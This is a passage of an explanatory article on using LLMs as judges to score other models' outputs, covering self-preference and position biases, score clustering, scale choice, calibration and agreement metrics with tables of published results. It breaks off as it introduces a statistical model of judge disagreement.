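# Using LLM judges for subjective scoring: same-family bias, miscalibrated scores and renormalisation

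## What an LLM judge does and what its scores can mean

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess the outputs of other models, called candidates. Developers use judges to assess qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness, tone or style, usually by giving a numerical score. Suppose a company wants a chatbot for its help desk. It puts the same customer questions to three candidates and has a judge rate every answer for helpfulness out of 10. The averages are 8.4, 8.2 and 8.0. The first chatbot may really be the most helpful, but the gaps may also be due to chance, in which case a second run could change the ranking. The judge may give nearly every answer an 8, which would make a gap of 0.2 points large. Or the judge may have scored the first chatbot higher because both come from the same developer.

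The obvious alternative to an LLM judge is to ask people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this "exceptionally slow and costly" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) add in *Quantiles, Not Points* that the cost recurs with every new model, prompt or use case. Conventional software is little help in scoring something like a travel blog post about Hawaii, because there is no answer key. Older automatic metrics count the words that a text shares with a reference text. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) compared one such metric, ROUGE, with human ratings of news summaries and found a rank correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. An LLM judge needs no reference text and can write out its reasons. Companies now use judges for regression testing (checking that a new version has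 not become worse), safety auditing and capability benchmarking, according to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026).

### Three forms of judging

Suppose a customer asks how to return a pair of shoes. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number on a fixed scale. It might give 7 out of 10 to an answer that explains the form but omits the deadline. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. It might choose the second answer because that one mentions the deadline. In checklist grading, the judge answers yes or no to each of several written criteria, such as "gives the deadline" (no) and "says where to find the form" (yes). The score is the share of criteria the answer meets, sometimes weighted. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) presents all three methods,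 calling them direct assessment, pairwise comparison and rubric-based evaluation.

Pairwise comparison is attractive because it needs no scale. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, so comparing three chatbots takes three pairs and comparing twenty takes 190. Long material is also a problem. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, wanted judges to compare recorded conversations of 25 minutes or more, but two of those together exceeded many models' input limits. Even when given transcripts instead of audio, two of their four judges picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time.

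Pointwise scoring avoids all this and is cheap, but each judge interprets the scale in its own way. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Checklist grading replaces the ten-point scale with yes-or-no questions, though a judge can still be strict or lenient about what counts as a yes.

### Where the practice came from

Two papers from 2023 made the practice common. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and had both GPT-4 and human experts compare the answers of six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. Liu and colleagues developed G-Eval, a method for pointwise scoring in which the judge receives a criterion such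 as coherence, writes its own evaluation steps, and gives a rating from 1 to 5. On news summaries, GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier metric.

The MT-Bench paper also named most of the biases that people still argue about. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. When they padded 23 answers with reworded copies of lists the answers already contained, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version as better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. They could not determine whether judges have self-enhancement bias, a preference for their own answers. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave themselves higher win rates than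 people gave them, but GPT-3.5 did not, and there was little data. Liu and colleagues raised a similar concern because their GPT-4 judge scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones, even where human readers preferred the human-written ones. They suspected that a model may use the same criteria when it writes and when it grades, but they also noted that people hardly agreed with one another about these summaries.

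### Noise and bias

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a judge that scores the same answer twice may give two different numbers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times each. On a ten-point scale, the scores for one answer typically differed from their average by about 0.6 points, so any single score has a margin of roughly 1.2 points either way. If one answer scores 8 and another scores 9 on a single question, that is therefore weak evidence that the second is better. The study is small (29 tasks, two older and fairly cheap judges), and Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so the exact figure will not apply to other judges.

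The help-desk averages are in better shape than single scores, because random errors partly cancel over many questions. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, put this in a formula. If a candidate answers n questions once each, and one judge drawn from a panel scores all the answers, the variance of the candidate's average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}} + \sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{n} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$$

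The terms divided by n are noise from differences in question difficulty, variation in the candidate's answers between attempts, and whatever is left, including the judge's own inconsistency. Adding questions shrinks all of these terms. The last term is the spread between judges, some of which score high and some low. It is not divided by n, so more questions do not reduce it.

Zhu and colleagues estimated these terms on MT-Bench with a panel of five judges. For GPT-5.2 as the candidate, the three noise terms add up to 1.27 and the judge term is 0.34. With 80 questions, the noise contributes a standard deviation of about 0.13 points and the choice of judge about 0.58. With 800 questions, the noise would fall to 0.04, but the judge contribution would stay at 0.58 because only adding judges reduces it. Even with more judges, the formula would not detect a bias shared by the whole panel, because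 it measures each judge against the panel's average.

Other work also suggests that running a judge repeatedly gives a more precise estimate of that judge's own score, which may still differ from the scores of other judges or trained humans. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges differed from one another two to four times as much as a single judge differed from itself over ten runs. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges marked student essays several times. One or two calls were enough to make a judge's score repeatable, yet on three of four sets of English essays even the best judge was further from a trained human marker than a second trained marker was. Turning off the models' randomness changed their average harshness by at most 9 points in 1,000.

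### Scale and ordering

Bias can distort a judge's scores but leave the ranking correct, or it can make the ranking wrong, and only the first problem is easy to fix. If people would have given the three chatbots 7.0, 6.5 and 6.0, the judge's scores of 8.4, 8.2 and 8.0 are too high and too close together, but they are in the right order, so a simple formula can convert them to the human scores. If people would instead have given 6.0, 7.0 and 6.5, the judge has ranked the worst chatbot first, and no formula that preserves the order of the scores can correct that.

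In the essay study, judges that correlated about equally well with human marks differed widely in harshness. Sunkavalli's main material was 977 practice essays for the Brazilian school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Yet their correlations with the human marks were 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so subtracting 200 points from every score doesn't change it. A team that picks its judge by correlation therefore won't detect the harshness. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed by the human marks but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsher judges.

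Zhu and colleagues' results on MT-Bench are a real example similar to the help-desk case. Five models answered the questions and then served as judges. The scores are averages out of 10.

| Candidate | Qwen judge | Llama judge | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
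| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Much of the disagreement between the judges comes from how they use the scale. The Gemini judge scores the three strongest candidates well over 1.5 points higher than the Qwen judge does, so the same model can get a 9.6 from one and an 8.0 from the other. The Qwen judge also uses a much narrower range. Its scores for all five candidates fall within 0.15 points, from 7.87 to 8.02, while the Claude judge's scores span 2.7 points.

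But the judges also rank the models differently. The Llama judge puts Claude first, the GPT judge puts GPT first, and the other three put Gemini first, though the Qwen judge has it tied with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that the panel as a whole ranks last. Rescaling the Qwen judge's scores to match the spread of the Claude judge's would not fix this, because the small model would still tie for first.

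Squeezing scores together can destroy their order. Liu and colleagues noticed that one digit, often the 3 on a five-point scale, dominated their judges' ratings, and that the judges gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Two summaries of different quality can then both get a 3, and no later arithmetic on those scores can separate them. Squeezing doesn't always occur, however. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, the judges scored weak writing relatively generously and strong writing relatively harshly in two of the four sets, but showed no such pattern in the third and the opposite pattern in the fourth.

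LLM judges sometimes rank items in much the same order as people do. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate the hatefulness of social media comments using a questionnaire already given to thousands of people. The scale built from the models' ratings alone had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scale, although the models set a much higher bar for the most serious questions, such as those about calls for violence or genocide. That figure pools nine models and ten questions per comment, so one judge with one question will usually do worse.

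How much each fault matters depends on what the company wants to do. If it only wants to pick the best of three chatbots, all scored by the same judge, a harsh scale is acceptable as long as the ordering is right. The scale matters if the company refuses to launch anything below 8, or wants to compare this year's 8.2 with last year's from a different judge. Renormalisation maps a judge's scores so that their distribution matches a reference distribution, which addresses only the scale. Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods that use human ratings to correct judge scores, and the median rank correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after correction.

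### Two senses of "calibration"

Researchers call this kind of correction calibration, but they also use the word when they study a judge's confidence. Züfle and colleagues calibrate a judge to put its scores on the human scale, so that a 7 from the judge means on average what a 7 from people means. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) use the word for how well a judge's confidence in its verdicts matches its accuracy. In this sense, a judge is well calibrated if about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual test groups verdicts by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies tests of this sort to 14 models.

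A judge can match the human scale without reporting its confidence accurately, and the reverse is also possible. A judge that scores every answer two points too low may still identify which of its verdicts are doubtful, while one whose average matches the human average may be very overconfident. Accurate confidence helps the company decide which cases to send to a person, but it doesn't show whether 8.4 is a high score. From here on, calibration means a match with the human scale.

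### Model families

A model family is a line of models from one developer that share much of their training, such as the 27-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. The judge and the candidate often belong to the same family because few developers make models good enough to judge with, and those are also the models that people want to compare. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as both judges and candidates in 2023, and Zhu and colleagues did the same with their five models in 2026. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini graded answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

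Models from different companies can also be related. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. They add that there is no agreed way to measure this. Vicuna, one of the MT-Bench candidates, is an early example. Its makers trained Meta's LLaMA on users' conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4. Training on about 3,000 of these conversations raised the smaller LLaMA model's MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small amount of such data is enough for a model to quickly learn a style that GPT-4 prefers. They thought people roughly shared this preference, in which case much of the gain was real.

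Pombal and colleagues distinguish a lenient judge, which overrates every model, from one that overrates its own outputs or those of related models more than those of unrelated models. Leniency would raise all three help-desk averages together, while favouritism would raise only the related chatbot's. If the judge had added half a point to the first chatbot's average because the two are related, the fair averages would be 7.9, 8.2 and 8.0, and the apparent winner would come last.

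## Setting up the scoring task

Before the help-desk company can score its three chatbots, it has to choose a judging format, a scale, the prompt wording and a way to get a number from the judge. All of these choices affect the scores, and some also affect the ranking.

The form depends partly on which human ratings are available for checking the judge. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses pointwise scoring for stories because its human ratings were scores from 1 to 5, which could be compared directly with the judge's. The form also depends on how capable the judge is. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested four judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with a known winner. With ties counted as half right, GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when it saw both answers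 together and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did better when it scored them separately (79.3%, against at most 76.8% when it saw both together). Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers at once requires a more capable judge.

### Width of the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales: 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks and allowed fractions on every scale, so that a narrow scale did not force coarse scores. For each item, they averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately. They measured agreement between the two sets of averages with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when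 one side is consistently harsher.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0 to 5 scale did best overall and the 0 to 10 scale did worst. On MT-Bench, which is closest to the help-desk case, 0 to 10 did best, but that may be chance because there were only 25 items. The students also agreed with one another slightly less on the 0 to 10 scale, which may explain some of its poor overall result. The choice of judge mattered more than the scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with the students was 0.816 and Mistral 7B's was 0.596.

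Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, kept the human scale fixed at 1 to 7 and varied only the judge's scale. Ten recent models rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, and the researchers converted all the scores to the human scale. The finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) were off by 0.08 points on average, and the coarser ones (1 to 7, and −3 to 3) by 0.15. The main problem was the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" when it was meant as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic.

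These results don't support one best width. A scale of 0 to 5 with decimals is a reasonable start, and the company can try a second scale on a sample that people have rated. In *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding research papers, whole-number scores clustered more and matched human ratings less well than scores with decimals. The company should keep the scale it picks, because doubling a score out of 5 does not give the score the judge would have given out of 10. When Li and colleagues compared each judge's scores for the same answers across the three scales, agreement averaged only about 0.74 for MT-Bench, though it was 0.95 for toxicity.

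### Score meanings and examples

A prompt to rate helpfulness from 1 to 5, with no further guidance, doesn't define what a 3 means. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how written guidance affects agreement with human scores. Their full prompt contained criteria, with a description of each score, and a reference answer that deserved a 5. With this prompt, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.666. The correlation fell to 0.591 without the criteria, 0.638 without the reference answer and 0.487 without either. Llama 3.1 70B's correlation fell further, from 0.641 with the full prompt to 0.346 without either.

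The descriptions can be short. Describing only scores 1 and 5 worked at least as well as describing all five. For the help desk, a 1 might be described as "leaves the question unanswered or gives wrong instructions" and a 5 as "lets the customer finish the return without asking again".

A more detailed prompt can also make a judge stricter. In another of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tasks, judges checked answers to hard exam questions against the correct answer. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of the judges' mistakes with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long one, although the total number of mistakes hardly changed. A team that rewrites its prompt halfway through a project may therefore change its scale without noticing.

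Even the order of the criteria can change a judge's rankings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares rankings from a fixed order with rankings from a balanced mix of orders. With GPT-OSS-120B, the judge least affected on average, the top-ranked answer differed between the two for 21% to 38% of prompts, depending on the dataset. Shuffling the order at random for each item is an easy remedy.

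Examples with human scores show the judge how people use the scale. They should cover the range of scores, and they can't also be used to test the judge. The study of psychological depth had 97 stories with human ratings. It set aside 20% as possible examples, grouped these by score to find representative ones, and kept the other 80% for testing the judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose example sentences on which their human raters agreed and whose average score was close to a whole number.

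The effect of examples is less clear, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff added instructions at the same time. For toxicity, agreement with people rose from 0.910 with the minimal prompt to 0.916 with three examples and fuller instructions, then to 0.941 with more examples, a description of each score and a reasoning procedure. For sentiment, agreement stayed at 0.96 throughout.

### Reasoning first

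Many prompts ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score. This seems to help mainly when the prompt gives little other guidance. In Yamauchi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with criteria and a reference answer had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores when it reasoned first and 0.664 when it didn't. Without criteria or a reference answer, the correlation was 0.487 with reasoning and 0.422 without. Newer models can reason internally before they answer, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing this reasoning from medium to low made no difference to accuracy on the exam questions. Their judges were given the correct answers, so the result may not apply to scoring helpfulness or tone.

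### Reading out the number

A language model doesn't compute a single score. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including the digits that could serve as the score. The usual practice is to take the most likely digit, or to draw one at random according to the probabilities. The alternative is to use all of them:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k k \cdot p(k)$$

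Here k is a possible score and p(k) is its probability. Suppose the judge gives a score of 7 probability 0.3, 8 probability 0.6 and 9 probability 0.1. The mean is 0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 7.8, while the most likely score is 8. For a second answer, the judge gives 7 probability 0.1, 8 probability 0.6 and 9 probability 0.3. The most likely score is again 8, so the two answers tie, but the second mean is 8.2. Taking the most likely score therefore loses the judge's slight preference for the second answer.

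Wang and colleagues compared the mean score with the most likely score on RewardBench and on MT-Bench answers for which human verdicts were unanimous. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored single answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. Most gains of this kind came from pairs whose most likely scores tied. These made up 17% of GPT-4o's pairs, and the mean was 72% accurate on them, compared with 50% for random guessing. Widening the scale to 1–99 did not reduce ties, as GPT-4o's most likely scores then tied on 20% of pairs.

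Taking the mean of the judge's score distribution helps less if the judge reasons before scoring. Once the judge has written its explanation, nearly all the probability is usually on one number. Without the explanation, the spread of GPT-4o's single-answer scores on RewardBench was more than twice as large. For judges that gave scores, leaving out the reasoning improved the mean's accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3%. But three of the four judges were small models, and all four are now old.

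Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, but the company can still estimate the same mean by asking for several scores and averaging them. Yamauchi and colleagues found that the average of five scores from GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores. The correlation was 0.647 for a majority vote among the five and 0.635 for a single score with randomness turned off.

### Why scores bunch near the top

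Judges often give most answers nearly the same high score. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed 480 chatbot answers that GPT-4.1 nano had scored from 0 to 1. This judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of them. Some bunching is legitimate, since modern chatbots give many good answers, but the reference scores from the stronger GPT-5 were much more spread out. 48% of GPT-5's scores were 0.85 or higher, compared with 86% of the judge's.

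One cause appears to be alignment training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models before and after this stage. The models scored translations, grammar corrections and the difficulty of words on a scale from 0 to 9. Their translation scores were widely spread before alignment training but clustered around 8 afterwards. The distributions then looked alike for most languages, even though the distributions of human scores differed.

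Sato and colleagues measured the clustering with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak. On English–German translations, the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5. The kurtosis of Google's Gemma 7B scores rose from 0.3 before alignment training to 128 after it, and their correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Gemma was an extreme case. Across the four models and seven language pairs, alignment training improved the correlation in 24 of 28 cases, because the trained models understood the task better, and this usually outweighed the harm from clustering. Developers don't publish all their training data, so Sato and colleagues couldn't say which part of it makes the models favour 8.

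They also tried three remedies. Making the models' output more random spread the scores out but did not make them more accurate than at the default setting. Reweighting the scores to match the distribution of human scores helped some models and harmed others. Changing the score range worked best, but the best range depended on the model and the task. For Gemma on English–German, the best range was 1 to 100, which gave a correlation of only 0.14. On English grammar corrections, 1 to 5 was best or joint best for three of the four models.

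A bias towards certain digits can't fully explain why LLM judges' scores differ from people's. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) estimates which numbers a model favours regardless of the input and corrects its scores for that bias. In one task, the judges gave most answers a 3, while people most often gave a 4. The models didn't generally favour 3, so the correction produced even more 3s.

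Sato and colleagues suggest that a team without human ratings could pick the judge with the lowest kurtosis, since judges with sharper peaks tended to be less accurate. Using kurtosis as the only test is risky, because a judge that scored at random would pass. Their untrained models had low kurtosis and were mostly worse judges.

### Showing both orders

Pairwise comparison avoids bunched scores but is open to position bias. The standard check is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Zarei, Chang and colleagues ran this check on four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), using summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

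The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 1%. When the article came last, the model tended to favour the second summary. Zarei and colleagues had already made the summaries about equally long, because with unequal lengths the longer one won 74% of the time. They suspect that judges rely on position when they can't detect a difference in quality.

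Newer judges vary widely in how much order affects their verdicts. On another set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons, usually in favour of the second summary, but affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's in only 142. *Tampered ML* (2026), in which models choose between a sound research design and a flawed one, reports a clear order effect even for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

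If the two verdicts conflict, the simplest rule is to call a tie, but this ignores how confident the judge was in each verdict. For example, if the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, the average still favours A at 65%. Wang and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 57% to 73%.

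Letting the judge answer "equal" does not reliably make its verdicts more consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to the basic prompt, consistency got worse in six of eight settings, often because a judge named a winner with the summaries in one order and said "equal" in the other. Consistency improved when the judge wrote an analysis of each summary first and then compared them on each of four criteria, with "equal" allowed. This cut inconsistent results by 44% to 65% relative to the same criteria without the analysis or the option. It also led to fewer decisions, with the same summary winning in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so the more consistent verdicts may not have been more accurate.

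### Choosing a fixed opponent

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of candidates, so popular benchmarks compare each candidate with one fixed opponent and rank the candidates by how often they win. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of opponent affects the ranking. They had five judges compare all pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They then tried each model as the fixed opponent and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the one from all pairs.

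Models of middling strength made the best opponents, and the strongest and weakest models made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.957 when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B and 0.818 when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the other models. The choice of opponent mattered as much as the choice of judge. The correlation with a human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst opponents, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges.

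A poorly chosen opponent also reduces the number of prompts that separate the models being compared. To detect that one model beats another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, a test needs about 617 such prompts. With o3 as the opponent, only 45% of prompts separated a typical pair of models, so the test would need 1,372 prompts in total. With the best opponent it would need 1,012, which is still more than the benchmark has.

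Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding a fixed opponent where possible. The help-desk company has three candidates, so comparing all three pairs takes no more comparisons than testing each candidate against an outside model. If the company only wants to know whether a new chatbot beats its current one, the current chatbot is the natural opponent. With more candidates, it should pick a middling model as the opponent, and a trial with ten prompts is usually enough to rule out a bad choice.

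### Subjective qualities

These choices matter most for qualities like helpfulness and tone. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing a single design choice moved the average sentiment score by more than 0.2 points in 3% of cases, but moved the average toxicity score by that much in 28%. People also disagreed more about toxicity than about sentiment. Judges also disagree with one another more on open-ended work. When Li and colleagues' six models scored on a 0 to 5 scale, their reliability as a panel was 0.96 for toxicity but 0.57 for news summaries. The students' reliability on the summaries was still 0.93.

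Pairwise comparison suits subjective qualities because it needs no scale. Sood argues that judges are better at comparing than at measuring, and reports that GPT-4.1 nano's scores identified the right winner in 22 of the 26 same-question pairs without tied scores. However, 18 of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and the scores were right on only four of the other eight. Comparing may be easier than scoring, but close calls can still be unreliable. In Zarei and colleagues' most consistent set-up, the order of the summaries still affected about 43% of verdicts on which was more informative, compared with 4% of verdicts on fluency.

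Pointwise scoring is the better choice when the company needs an absolute standard, such as a minimum score for launch, or when it has many candidates or a small judge. The company should then average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, or average the scores from several runs, since subjective differences are often smaller than a whole point.

Checklist grading works best when the company can define the quality being scored. "Apologises for the delay" is easier to check than "has a warm tone", and a failed criterion shows the developers what to fix. But a checklist can miss what makes an answer pleasant to read, and a judge can still favour its own outputs when using one. The help desk could sensibly use a checklist for the facts that every answer must contain and pairwise comparison for tone, with each pair judged in both orders.

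## Checking the judge against human ratings

Whatever set-up the help-desk company chooses, it needs people to rate some of the same answers to find out whether the judge's scores match human opinion. It then needs a measure of agreement, and which judge looks best can depend on the measure it chooses.

### Four measures of agreement

Rank correlation compares the judge's order with people's, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the judge's score and the human score for the same answer. Exact match is the share of answers that get the same score from both. Wasserstein distance ignores which score belongs to which answer. It measures how far, on average, the judge's scores must move for their distribution to match the human one. With n answers, judge scores j and human scores h, the error and the distance are

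$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|j_i-h_i| \qquad \text{distance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|j_{(i)}-h_{(i)}|$$

The bracketed subscripts mean that i counts positions after sorting each list from lowest to highest.

Suppose people give five answers the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three judges score the same answers.

| Judge | Scores | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Exact match | Wasserstein distance |
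|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Q | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 2.4 | 20% | 0 |
| R | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | 1.2 | 20% | 1.2 |

Judge P ranks the answers in the right order but scores them all two points too high, so subtracting 2 from each score corrects them completely. Judge Q ranks the answers in reverse order, and renormalisation can't fix this because Q already uses each score exactly as often as people do. Judge R has the lowest error of the three but is useless for choosing between answers.

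A judge can therefore have a high rank correlation with human ratings while using the wrong scale, or a low Wasserstein distance while putting items in the wrong order. Mean absolute error combines both faults in one number. Exact match counts a near miss the same as a large one, which is why Q beats P on it. The company needs at least one metric for order and one for scale.

Exact match can also look good by chance when one verdict is very common. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark on following complicated instructions, judges gave the same pass-or-fail verdict about 95% of the time. But about 90% of the items pass under any judge, so two judges would agree on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

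$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64 for these judges. Kappa can also rule out judges whose scores correlate well with human scores. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test of whether their kappa was in the human range.

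### Single answers and whole models

A judge can agree with people on most questions and still rank the models wrongly. Suppose people prefer chatbot A's answer on 52 of 100 questions and chatbot B's on 48. A judge that makes 30 mistakes, 15 in each direction, is only 70% accurate but still puts A ahead, 52 to 48. A second judge that makes 5 mistakes, all in B's favour, is 95% accurate but puts B ahead, 53 to 47.

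*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) was the first large-scale test of this. In it, 48 judges scored the answers of 63 models to 500 prompts. The paper compared each judge's ranking of the models with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Ten language models, each with four different judging prompts, made up forty of the judges. The other eight were reward models, which developers train to output a quality score. The paper measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

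The best judge reached 0.83, meaning roughly one pair of models in twelve was in the wrong order. Judges that did better on the single comparisons in RewardBench did not always rank models better. Gera and colleagues also found that some judges exaggerate the gaps between models without changing their ranking. When people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time.

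Many people concluded from such work that LLM judges rank models well even when they disagree with human raters about single answers. Han and Kim (2026) tested that claim in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, using thresholds they had fixed in advance. Five LLM judges compared answers from nine models in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, each with one user's vote.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking |
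|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 |

The claim held for only two judges, and the median tau was 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine models, Haiku ordered 2 differently from Arena users and Luna 15. The larger Claude models agreed with Arena users less than Haiku did, but Han and Kim point out that this doesn't make Haiku's preferences more correct.

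More verdicts would not make the weaker judges reliable. Han and Kim checked how many verdicts it took to reliably find the human winner in the 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference. For 22 pairs, 25 verdicts from either Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough, while for eight pairs it took 50 or more human votes. These two judges were therefore less noisy than individual voters. Even 100 verdicts from Luna were not enough for 16 pairs, because its average preference was wrong or too close to even.

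The company should therefore check its judge at both levels. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for making charts, does this by comparing judges with people on individual criteria, each task's total score and the final ranking of models. But the help desk has only three chatbots, which makes three pairs to rank, so a correct ranking could easily be luck.

### Separating the judge's habits from the candidates' quality

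In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute propose a statistical model that explains why a judge and people disagree, which a single agreement figure doesn't do. The paper calls judges "autograders".

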